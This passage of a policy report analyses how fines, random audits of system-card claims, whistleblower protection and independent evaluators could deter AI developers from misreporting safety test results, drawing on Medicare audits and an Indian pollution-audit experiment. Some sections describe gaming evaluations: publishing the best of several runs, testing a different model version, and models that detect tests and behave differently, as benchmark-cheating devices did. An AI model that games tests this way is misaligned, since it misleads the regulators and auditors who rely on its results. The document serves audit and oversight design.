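The developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under California's law, the attorney general would have to prove 100 separate violations to cancel the gain, and one false figure would not be enough. Lawmakers considered larger penalties, but even those would have been too low in this example. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely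 with California*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the New York stakes "modest".

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, tied the penalty to the cost of a model's computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company would have paid up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or as much as $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. The bill also required yearly outside audits. A draft of SB 53 kept an audit requirement but delayed it until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

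The EU's fines are the only ones in the table that could deter this developer by themselves. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a request and refusing it access to a model. Deterring the developer would take a 17% chance of detection, so auditors who found 60% of faults would have to examine about 28% of reports. Those figures assume the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, $60 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer. And because 3% of turnover is only 11 days of revenue, even certain detection and the full 3% fine would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that.

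A fine tied to the gain avoids this problem. New York recently raised its penalties for corporations convicted of crimes, and one maximum is now three times the financial gain (New York State Senate, *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law*, 2025). With F = 3G, any chance of detection above one in three is enough, however large the gain. This law is separate from the RAISE Act, whose penalties are civil.

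A regulator could also try to take the gain away on top of the fine. Misreporting would then pay only if the chance of detection were below G ÷ (G + F), the form Avenhaus uses for arms control. With a $100 million gain and a $1 million fine, that threshold is still 99%. Even if the regulator recovers the profit, it can't undo the gain in customers from a month's lead over competitors.

The chance of detection is probably far below these levels in California and New York, where nobody has to audit the reports. Both states' laws also excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer may not be fined even if a figure is proven wrong. This excuse does not cover a developer that breaks its own safety framework, which is a separate violation in AGORA's text of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

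Fines are only part of what a company can lose. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, warns of lost goodwill among users. A regulator may also delay the next release or restrict the current one. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists corrective measures among the European Commission's powers. Investors may sue if a false safety claim propped up the share price. Suppose a proven false report cost the imaginary developer $150 million through a delay, $50 million in lost customers and $100 million in a settlement with investors. With California's $1 million fine, the total is $301 million, and a 33% chance of detection would be enough to deter false reporting.

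Those three sums are guesses, and the real ones could be much smaller. xAI released a model that scored far above the company's own published limit, explained the exception, and went on releasing models. Most of these costs also arise only if the public learns of the fault, so publishing audit findings may deter companies more than a modestly larger fine would.

### How many claims to check

Auditors can detect false claims with a small random sample if such claims are common. When 5% of a very large set of claims is false, the chance that 59 random checks all find true claims is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. The required number of checks is almost the same for ten thousand claims as for ten million. If only 1% are false, the auditor needs 299 checks for the same chance.

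A system card is much shorter. Suppose it contains 60 claims, 3 of them false, and the auditor checks 20 without repeating any. The chance of missing all three is

(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.29

so the auditor finds at least one about 71% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take 38 checks. If only one claim is false, 20 checks find it with a probability of just one in three. This is a serious weakness for AI, where a single score can decide a release.

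Medicare auditors can also use a sample to estimate the total overpaid to a provider. Asher, Wang and Morse (2025), in *Realizing the Full Potential of Extrapolation Audits to Address Improper Payments*, give the example of a provider that received $10 million in a year. If 30% of the money in a random sample was overpaid, the government can demand 30% of the total, or $3 million, without examining the other bills. If it didn't extrapolate, it would recover only the overpayments in the sample, which might be a few thousand dollars.

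In traditional Medicare, CMS normally applies this method only to providers that have a record of high error rates or that kept making errors after CMS had advised them. It also encourages its contractors to demand no more than the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. If the sample had 100 bills of equal size, each either right or wholly wrong, that lower end would be about $2.4 million. Demanding the lower figure protects providers from an unlucky sample, but a typical offender then repays less than it was overpaid. Asher and colleagues want CMS to drop both restrictions.

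Errors in safety claims can't be added up in this way. An auditor could estimate that 5% of the claims in a system card are wrong, but a false figure on biological weapons matters more than several on minor tests. A more useful rule would be to check every claim, at the developer's expense, if the sample contains one serious fault.

### When the auditor could be wrong

Two honest runs of the same test rarely give the same score. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 40% of questions, and the developer and the auditor each test it on 200 questions. Their scores will typically differ by about 5 points (one standard deviation). If the auditor reports a fault whenever it finds a rate of dangerous answers at least 10 points higher than the developer's, an honest result will fail about 2% of the time. Across 20 such results, an honest company would fail at least once about a third of the time.

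False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest companies risk the penalty too. If an audit wrongly judges an honest report to be false with probability a, a company gains by misreporting when G > p × (d − a) × F. An auditor who catches 80% of false reports but also wrongly accuses 33% of honest ones deters misreporting no better than one who catches 47% and makes no false accusations.

Widening the margin to about 14 points would cut the chance of falsely accusing an honest company to roughly 5%, but it would also let a dishonest company understate its score by several points. Using 800 questions in both tests achieves the same 5% chance with a 7-point margin. If enough questions exist, adding them is usually better than widening the margin.

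Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989), in *Randomness in tax enforcement*, find that in most cases taxpayers report more income when they are unsure what an auditor will find. A developer unsure of the auditor's verdict might similarly treat a borderline score as a fail. But developers can also use vague rules as an excuse, as when OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous. Test scores are numbers, so it is safer to agree the margin in advance.

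### Random or targeted?

A targeted audit usually finds more faults per check, because the auditor looks where something seems wrong. But the auditor needs a reason for suspicion, and an AI regulator oversees too few developers to tell when one stands out. Targeting by topic is easier, because claims about biological weapons clearly matter more than claims about spelling.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer that knows where an auditor will look and moves its safety work there. Their worked example uses invented numbers and has three kinds of harm, one of which matters three times as much as each of the others. When the auditor gives all three equal attention, the developer leaves about 84% of each harm in place. When the auditor concentrates on the most important one, the developer cuts it to 69% but lets the other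 two rise to 95%. The weighted total falls by about 5%, so targeting helps in this example, but Burnat and Davidson show that auditing in proportion to harm isn't always the best policy.

A sensible audit therefore combines the two approaches. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how to divide a resource among people who all want more of it when the person dividing it can audit only some of their claims. Their best scheme includes "targeted random audits". For a system card with 60 claims and 20 checks, the auditor could always check the 5 claims that decide whether the developer may release the model, and draw 15 of the other 55 by lot. Each ordinary claim would still have a 27% chance of a check, compared with 33% if the auditor drew all 20 at random. In return, the developer could not change any of the 5 deciding claims without facing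 a check.

### A random audit, step by step

A random audit of a system card could work like this, whoever hires the auditor:

1. The auditor lists every claim that a test could contradict. Each entry records the score, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the limits on tokens and attempts, and the rule for discarding runs. A statement such as "our safeguards are adequate" goes on the list only when the developer has specified what result would prove it wrong.
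2. Before the draw, the developer confirms the list and agrees a margin of error for each score. It also deposits a sealed copy of its logs, including unpublished runs, and a digital fingerprint of the model. From then on it can correct a claim only in public. (SB 53's record-keeping rule doesn't mention test logs.)
3. The auditor selects the claims that decide the release and draws others by lot, using a number neither side controls, such as the result of a later public lottery.
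4. The auditor opens the logs for those claims, recalculates each score and counts the runs behind it.
5. The auditor repeats the tests on the released version, through an ordinary customer account where possible. When a test requires the safeguards to be off, the developer supplies that version and the auditor checks its fingerprint. The auditor also repeats some tests with more tokens and attempts, to find out whether the original limits held the score down.
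6. If a result falls outside the agreed margin, the developer can respond, and the auditor runs a larger test before publishing a finding.

The logs and the repeat test catch different faults. Suppose again that a model lies 52% of the time, the limit is 50%, and the developer ran the test ten times and published the lowest score, 49%. A repeat test would probably give about 52%, too close to 49% to prove anything, but the logs would show the other nine runs. If the developer instead tested a different version of the model, its logs could look perfect, and only the repeat test would expose the problem.

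Neither check helps much if the model detects the test. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones whose software boosts performance during well-known benchmarks. Rerunning the same benchmark would produce the same inflated score.

### With so few companies, what should the lot decide?

Tax authorities can pick a few people to audit at random from millions of taxpayers. Random selection may be of little use for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If there were six companies and a regulator audited one a year, each would wait six years on average, by which time its current models would be long out of date. A company that had just been audited might also relax because it believed, correctly or not, that it wouldn't be picked again soon.

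The regulator should randomly select claims and dates to audit, rather than companies. Suppose six companies each publish five system cards a year, with 60 claims in each, and the regulator can make 300 checks. It could check every claim from one randomly chosen company, or ten random claims from every system card, which would audit every company each year. Either way, a single false claim has a one-in-six chance of being checked. But if a system card contains three false claims, the regulator has a 43% chance of finding at least one by selecting claims, compared with 17% by selecting a company.

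The timing of audits matters because a product can change after it passes a test. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. An auditor who tests a model only on launch day could miss a similar change, so auditors should repeat some tests on random days after release.

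Avenhaus studies the timing of inspections at a single site, such as a nuclear plant. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and quicker, less reliable ones during the year shorten the time a violator can profit. The same reasoning applies to an early release. If a false report earns $100 million over a month and the regulator can stop the release when it finds the fault, finding it after a week cuts the gain to about $23 million. A $1 million fine would still be too small to deter false reporting, but the chance of detection needed to deter it with the EU's maximum fine would fall from 17% to about 4%.

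## Have audits and whistleblower suits worked in Medicare?

Medicare has tried both auditing and paying whistleblowers, with very uneven results. One audit programme saved the government many times its cost, mainly because hospitals changed their behaviour. Another, which checks the diagnoses that private insurers report, spent about $150 million auditing payments for 2011 to 2013 but had recovered nothing from those audits by early 2023.

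### The hospital audits that paid off

In 2011 Medicare let private firms, known as recovery audit contractors, start reclaiming payments for unnecessary hospital admissions. Medicare generally pays a set price for a stay, whatever its length, which had made short stays very profitable. Four firms each covered one part of the country. A firm's software picked out suspicious bills, and a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's records. If the firm judged the admission unnecessary, the hospital had to give the payment back, and the firm kept between 9% and 12.5% of whatever the hospital didn't win back on appeal. The sums reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

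Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, measured how hospitals responded. The firms targeted hospitals that looked wasteful, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would have been misleading. Shi instead compared hospitals near the borders between firms' territories, where neighbours could face very different audit risks because some firms were much more aggressive than others. At one hospital in Oklahoma, the local firm audited 1.44% of admissions, while the firm across the border in Kansas audited an average of 5.42% at the hospitals nearby. From 2007 to 2015, Shi followed 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border. A hospital's own conduct could still have attracted auditors, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in its state.

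Each additional percentage point of admissions audited in 2011 reduced a hospital's admissions by 1.1% that year and by 1.9% in 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6% in 2012, while longer stays hardly changed. Admissions did not clearly recover after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014, though Shi's estimates of total admissions for 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out a return to normal. The fall in short stays is better established.

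The savings depend partly on how much of the reclaimed money Medicare kept. In August 2014 it offered to return part of the money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. The table gives Shi's figures for one extra percentage point of auditing at one hospital, added up to 2015:

| | If Medicare returned 68% of the money | If Medicare kept all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
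| Spending deterred | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
| Total saved | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Saved per dollar of auditors' fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

Shi's main finding, that deterrence produced about nine-tenths of the savings, therefore depends on counting the refunds. Without them, deterrence accounts for closer to three-quarters of the savings, still far more than the auditors recovered. Officials had judged the programme only by the money it recovered, so they missed most of the benefit. The $24 to $29 estimate is somewhat high because it includes the firms' fees but not Medicare's cost of handling appeals.

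Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Their administrative costs jumped in 2011 and fell back within about a year, although the audits continued, which suggests one-off purchases more than ongoing paperwork. Many hospitals bought software that checks, while the patient is still in the emergency department, whether an admission meets Medicare's rules.

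### Did patients suffer?

Hospitals might have saved Medicare money by turning away people who needed to be admitted. To test for this, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred the audit firms from questioning an admission if the patient's stay crossed two midnights, counting from arrival at the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. crosses a second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. has to stay for 47. Arriving just after midnight therefore raised the risk of an audit for a reason unrelated to the patient's health.

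Shi compared people who arrived at Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, hospitals admitted 0.7 percentage points fewer of the later arrivals and kept about 0.7 points more of them under observation. Admissions fell by up to a quarter among patients of medium severity, about whom doctors had the most doubt. Even these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

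This is good evidence that the audits mostly prevented admissions of little value. The Florida records don't include deaths, though, and a month is too short to detect slower harm. Shi looked for an effect on deaths in Medicare data and found none, but treats that result as only suggestive because those data identify emergency visits unreliably.

### What the hospital audits did not test

The firms were mostly checking whether patients needed to be in hospital. Hospitals weren't hiding these admissions, and they could avoid trouble by admitting fewer people. A company that files false reports can respond to audits by reporting honestly, but it can also hide the false reports better. We therefore can't tell from Shi's estimates how much auditing would reduce false reporting. Hospitals that faced more audits did record fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted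 were presumably sicker, so upcoding may have fallen too.

Many of the unnecessary admissions were probably honest mistakes. The full drop in admissions took about two years, whereas other studies that Shi cites found that spending fell almost immediately when the government cracked down on fraud. A hospital that makes mistakes has to change its procedures, which takes longer than stopping deliberate fraud. An AI developer that tests its models carelessly might also respond to audits gradually.

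The audits worked even though Medicare added no fine and the firms audited only 4% of admissions at the peak. This is surprising because handing back a gain is normally too weak a penalty when most offenders escape. But a hospital that lost its payment had already paid for the patient's care, so it lost more than its profit on the stay. Hospitals also gave up the admissions that mattered least to them, and a small risk is enough to change a close decision. A false test result that lets an AI company release its main product a month early is worth far more to the company than one of those admissions was to a hospital, so a 4% audit rate with no fine would probably not prevent it.

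### The insurer audits that stalled

CMS checks Medicare Advantage insurers' reports through an audit called Risk Adjustment Data Validation, or RADV. It samples an insurer's members and asks for the medical records behind the diagnoses that raised the insurer's payments. The record of a face-to-face visit must support each diagnosis. If CMS finds no such support, it can conclude that it overpaid the insurer for that member.

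How much an insurer owes after an audit depends on whether CMS can extrapolate from the sample to everyone the contract covers. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives the example of a contract worth $1 billion. If 5% of the diagnoses in the sample fail, the insurer owes $50 million with extrapolation. Without it, the same error rate in a sample of 200 members at $12,000 each (figures chosen for illustration) would mean the insurer owes $120,000.

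CMS's first round of audits covered payments for 2007. It audited 37 contracts and identified $13.7 million in overpayments, without extrapolating from its sample, according to Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025). OIG audited some insurers for the same year and, by extrapolating, estimated hundreds of millions of dollars in overpayments. CMS proposed in 2010 to extrapolate too, but insurers objected that its method would be unfair.

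The insurers' objection has merit, because CMS calculates what each diagnosis is worth from traditional Medicare's records, which also contain mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 patients there have diabetes on record but only 900 have it, and that each real case adds $4,000 to a patient's costs. The total is $3.6 million, which comes to $3,600 per recorded diagnosis. An insurer with the same mix of real and mistaken cases would receive $3.6 million, exactly what diabetes adds to its costs. If an audit then took back the money for the 100 mistaken cases, the insurer would be $360,000 short. In 2012 CMS accepted the point and promised a deduction, the "fee-for-service adjuster", to allow for errors in traditional Medicare.

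Traditional Medicare's data also contains errors that favor insurers. It leaves some conditions unrecorded, which raises what insurers are paid for each recorded one. Whether insurers need a deduction therefore has to be settled with data. In 2018, CMS published a study that found the errors had no effect on payments, and proposed dropping the deduction. Insurers obtained the data and attacked the study, and CMS stopped relying on it.

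Meanwhile, the audits remained unfinished. CMS had reviewed the payments for 2011 to 2013 and found an estimated $683.2 million in overpayments, according to *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae*, which Fiedler, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to support the government in court. CMS had never applied the adjuster in an audit it issued, but its promise to use one had still delayed the results.

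In February 2023 CMS issued a final rule that allowed extrapolation without an adjuster, but only for payments from 2018 onwards. For 2011 to 2017, CMS would collect only the overpayments for the people in its samples, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *CMS’s Final Rule on Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation*. This in effect wrote off most of the $683.2 million.

Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its reasons for it. In 2018 CMS had relied on its study and on the argument that an adjuster would unfairly favour insurers that happened to face an audit. In 2023 it argued mainly that the law's requirement of equivalent payment did not apply to audits. The judge held that the public had not had a fair chance to comment on that argument (WilmerHale, *Decision Vacating CMS Rule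 Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*, 2025). The judge did not decide whether insurers are entitled to an adjuster. By then, about 15 years after first proposing extrapolation, CMS had not used it to set an overpayment in any RADV audit.

The government appealed. In its *Reply Brief for Appellants* (June 2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that an agency must give notice of a rule's provisions but not of every reason for them, and that Humana could not name any court that had struck down a rule on this ground.

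In May 2025, before the ruling, CMS had announced that it would audit every Medicare Advantage contract every year and clear its backlog of audits through 2024 by early 2026. After the ruling, it expected only to begin the audits for 2020 by February 2026, according to Veradigm's *CMS Appeals Court Ruling on Medicare Advantage RADV*.

On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new audit rules. It estimates that they could bring in an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and CMS has collected none of this money yet. Given what happened to the $683.2 million, the estimate is better evidence of the size of the problem than of what insurers will pay.

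OIG has also kept auditing. Mintz describes many of its recent audits as targeted. They typically focus on diagnoses that look doubtful from the bills alone, such as an acute stroke that a doctor recorded but no hospital treated. In September 2026, OIG reported that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had together been overpaid almost $180 million over two years (Parduhn 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). OIG can recommend repayment, but collecting the money is up to CMS.

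### Why the results differed

One difference was that the hospital audits were faster. The auditors could look back three years, and within two years of starting to audit unnecessary admissions they were reclaiming billions of dollars. CMS didn't begin auditing 2018 payments to insurers until November 2024. By then, the managers who chose how to code in 2018 might well have changed jobs, and the insurers had kept any overpayments for six years.

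The hospital auditors also reclaimed money bill by bill, examining 4.5 million hospital stays between 2010 and 2020, so they had no need to extrapolate. This made their work harder to stop in court. A hospital that won an appeal got back the payment for one stay, whereas Humana's lawsuit removed the method that every large recovery from insurers depended on.

Hospitals and insurers both fought back politically. Hospital complaints led Medicare to pause its audits in 2014, and when the audits resumed late in 2015, the audit firms had much less freedom. By then hospitals had already bought the software and changed their admissions. Insurers blocked changes before they took effect. According to HealthLeaders' *Medicare Advantage Insurers Face New Curbs on Overcharges in Trump Plan*, federal officials drafted limits on chart reviews (searches of old notes for extra diagnoses) in January 2014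 and dropped them within months, after what one official called an "uproar" from the industry.

There is little sign that RADV restrained insurers in the meantime. Fiedler and colleagues cite MedPAC's estimate that heavier coding has brought insurers $233 billion in extra payments since 2007. Even well-run audits would have prevented only some of these payments, since patients' charts supported many of the extra diagnoses.

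### What an AI regulator could copy

Nobody can reclaim an overpayment from an AI developer that published a misleading score, so almost all the benefit of auditing would have to come from deterrence. A regulator that judged its auditors by the number of faults they found would repeat Medicare's mistake with the hospital audits, because an audit programme that finds very little might be a waste of money or might have made developers more careful. Shi could tell the difference only because similar hospitals faced different auditors. An AI regulator could create a similar comparison by checking more claims in some randomly chosen system cards than in others, and announcing in advance how many it would check in each. With so few developers, though, it would need several years to learn much.

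The dispute over the adjuster has a close parallel in AI. Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold using tests that allow 2.5 million tokens per task, and the model crosses it when an auditor repeats the tests with 50 million. The developer could fairly object that it chose the threshold for the lower limit, just as insurers complained that CMS set prices from unaudited records and then audited insurers against a stricter standard. But attackers won't stop at 2.5 million tokens, as the auditor could fairly reply. Regulators should settle this before the first audit by setting the threshold and the test conditions together.

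They should also write down how a failed sample leads to a penalty, and give all their reasons when they first propose the rule. CMS lost in Texas over how it explained its rule, and the court did not find that its audits were inaccurate. AI companies can afford lawsuits at least as well as health insurers can, and a delay of a few years would span several generations of models.

### Paying insiders to sue

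The US government also relies on people inside companies to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The Act also lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting.

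*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by economist Jetson Leder-Luis, estimates how much Medicare spending these suits deter. According to Shi's summary, they prevented about $7 of further spending for every dollar that companies paid in settlements. By that measure, deterrence accounts for seven-eighths of the total benefit, close to Shi's own figure for the hospital audits. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies cover different kinds of enforcement, and the hospital audits mostly didn't involve fraud, as these suits do. But the ratio covers only cases that ended in a payment, so it leaves out what companies spent defending themselves against unsuccessful suits.

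In January 2026 the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to a $556 million settlement, a record for Medicare Advantage. The government alleged that Kaiser had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018 and received about $1 billion in improper payments as a result. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing, according to Briefly's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan*. Whistleblowers started the case, and the Justice Department announced in July 2021 that it was joining six of their lawsuits, the earliest filed in 2013. At the usual rates, the whistleblowers' share of the settlement would be between $83 million and $139 million.

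The Kaiser case shows why insiders matter. If someone adds a false diagnosis to both the patient's chart and the insurer's report, a RADV audit will find nothing wrong. But an employee who helped add diagnoses after the visit knows how they got there, which no sample of charts would reveal.

But the case also took more than 12 years, and the settlement was little more than half of what Kaiser had allegedly gained. The law would have allowed the government to recover about $3 billion, but the government settles for less to avoid the risk of losing at trial. If the allegations were right, Kaiser would have been better off even after paying, and other insurers can make the same calculation.

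### Who would speak up at an AI company?

The False Claims Act covers few AI safety reports, because a system card is not a bill to the government. It might apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and made a false safety claim that affected the agency's decision to pay. Otherwise, insiders have to rely on laws that protect them from punishment but offer no reward:

| | Who has protection | Where they can report | Reward |
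|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | The government, through a lawsuit | Normally 15% to 30% of the money recovered |
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the matter | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public | None required |

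SB 53 protects certain employees who report a developer when they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The law's main weakness is that it covers too few employees. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that someone deleted nine of ten test runs may not be protected, although other California laws might help.

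The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has extended it to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, but most leading developers employ the bulk of their researchers in the United States, and it is unclear how far a European law could protect someone who works in San Francisco.

Adding a whistleblower reward to California's law would achieve little at its current fines. A whistleblower who received 30% of the $1 million maximum would get $300,000, perhaps less than a year's pay for a senior researcher who might never work at a leading lab again. The same share of the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $180 million. Rewards can also attract weak accusations, and they may tempt people to wait while the damage grows. An early warning about AI matters far more than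 a later fine, so a reward should probably depend on how quickly the person reported.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

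Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help attackers, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues have to guess which conversations might get them fired.

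SB 53 does not include outside evaluators on its list of people to whom an employee can safely report. A researcher who told the attorney general about a misleading test result would clearly be protected, but one who told the evaluator METR, which is far better placed to understand the problem, might not be. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list and specifying what employees may share with them.

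## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Medicare hired the firms that audited its hospitals, but under the White House accord each AI company hires its own auditor. The best test of whether this matters is an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment changed how auditors got their clients and their pay. The auditors then reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

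### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

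The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
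- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Readings can cluster just below a limit for innocent reasons, so a second measurement was needed to show that auditors were making numbers up.

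The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters harder on the day. This partly excuses the auditors, but it can't explain most of the gap, because factories under the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and their auditors still reported many more violations.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. A separate survey, roughly six months after the last audits, found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new system. It fell most at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had a record of acting on bad readings. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest audits would probably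 have reduced pollution less if the regulator hadn't acted on them.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fixed fee, the rechecks or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped by itself, but it is weaker than the main result because they did not choose at random which auditors got it.

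The new system didn't work simply by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories it was assigned to than at factories that had hired it. So these firms knew how to do honest audits, and did them when it was in their financial interest.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks achieve little if a reputation for leniency still brings auditors clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. If auditors are paid more but not rechecked, they can keep the extra money and take bribes as well.

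An example with invented figures shows how much it matters who chooses the auditor. Suppose an honest but damaging report would cost an auditor a client worth $3 million in future profit. If someone rechecks one report in five and never misses a false one, the auditor will stay honest only if being caught costs it more than $3 million ÷ 0.2, or $15 million. If a regulator assigns the clients, the auditor loses nothing by being honest, and with the same rechecks, the expected penalty only has to exceed whatever bribe the company is willing to offer.

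Credit ratings offer a second case, because companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. It's hard to see how different methods alone would explain that. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams inside a single agency that judged the same complex securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned raters at random, so this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, but it supports the same conclusion.

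### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Both companies said the evaluators would decide what to publish. But in October *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said the companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

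Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR as the organisation with employee-like access and says Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these terms from the announcement.

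OpenAI has been more cautious. It had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the agreements it announced on 16 November put evaluators on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people controlling them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they are supposed to. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

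In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

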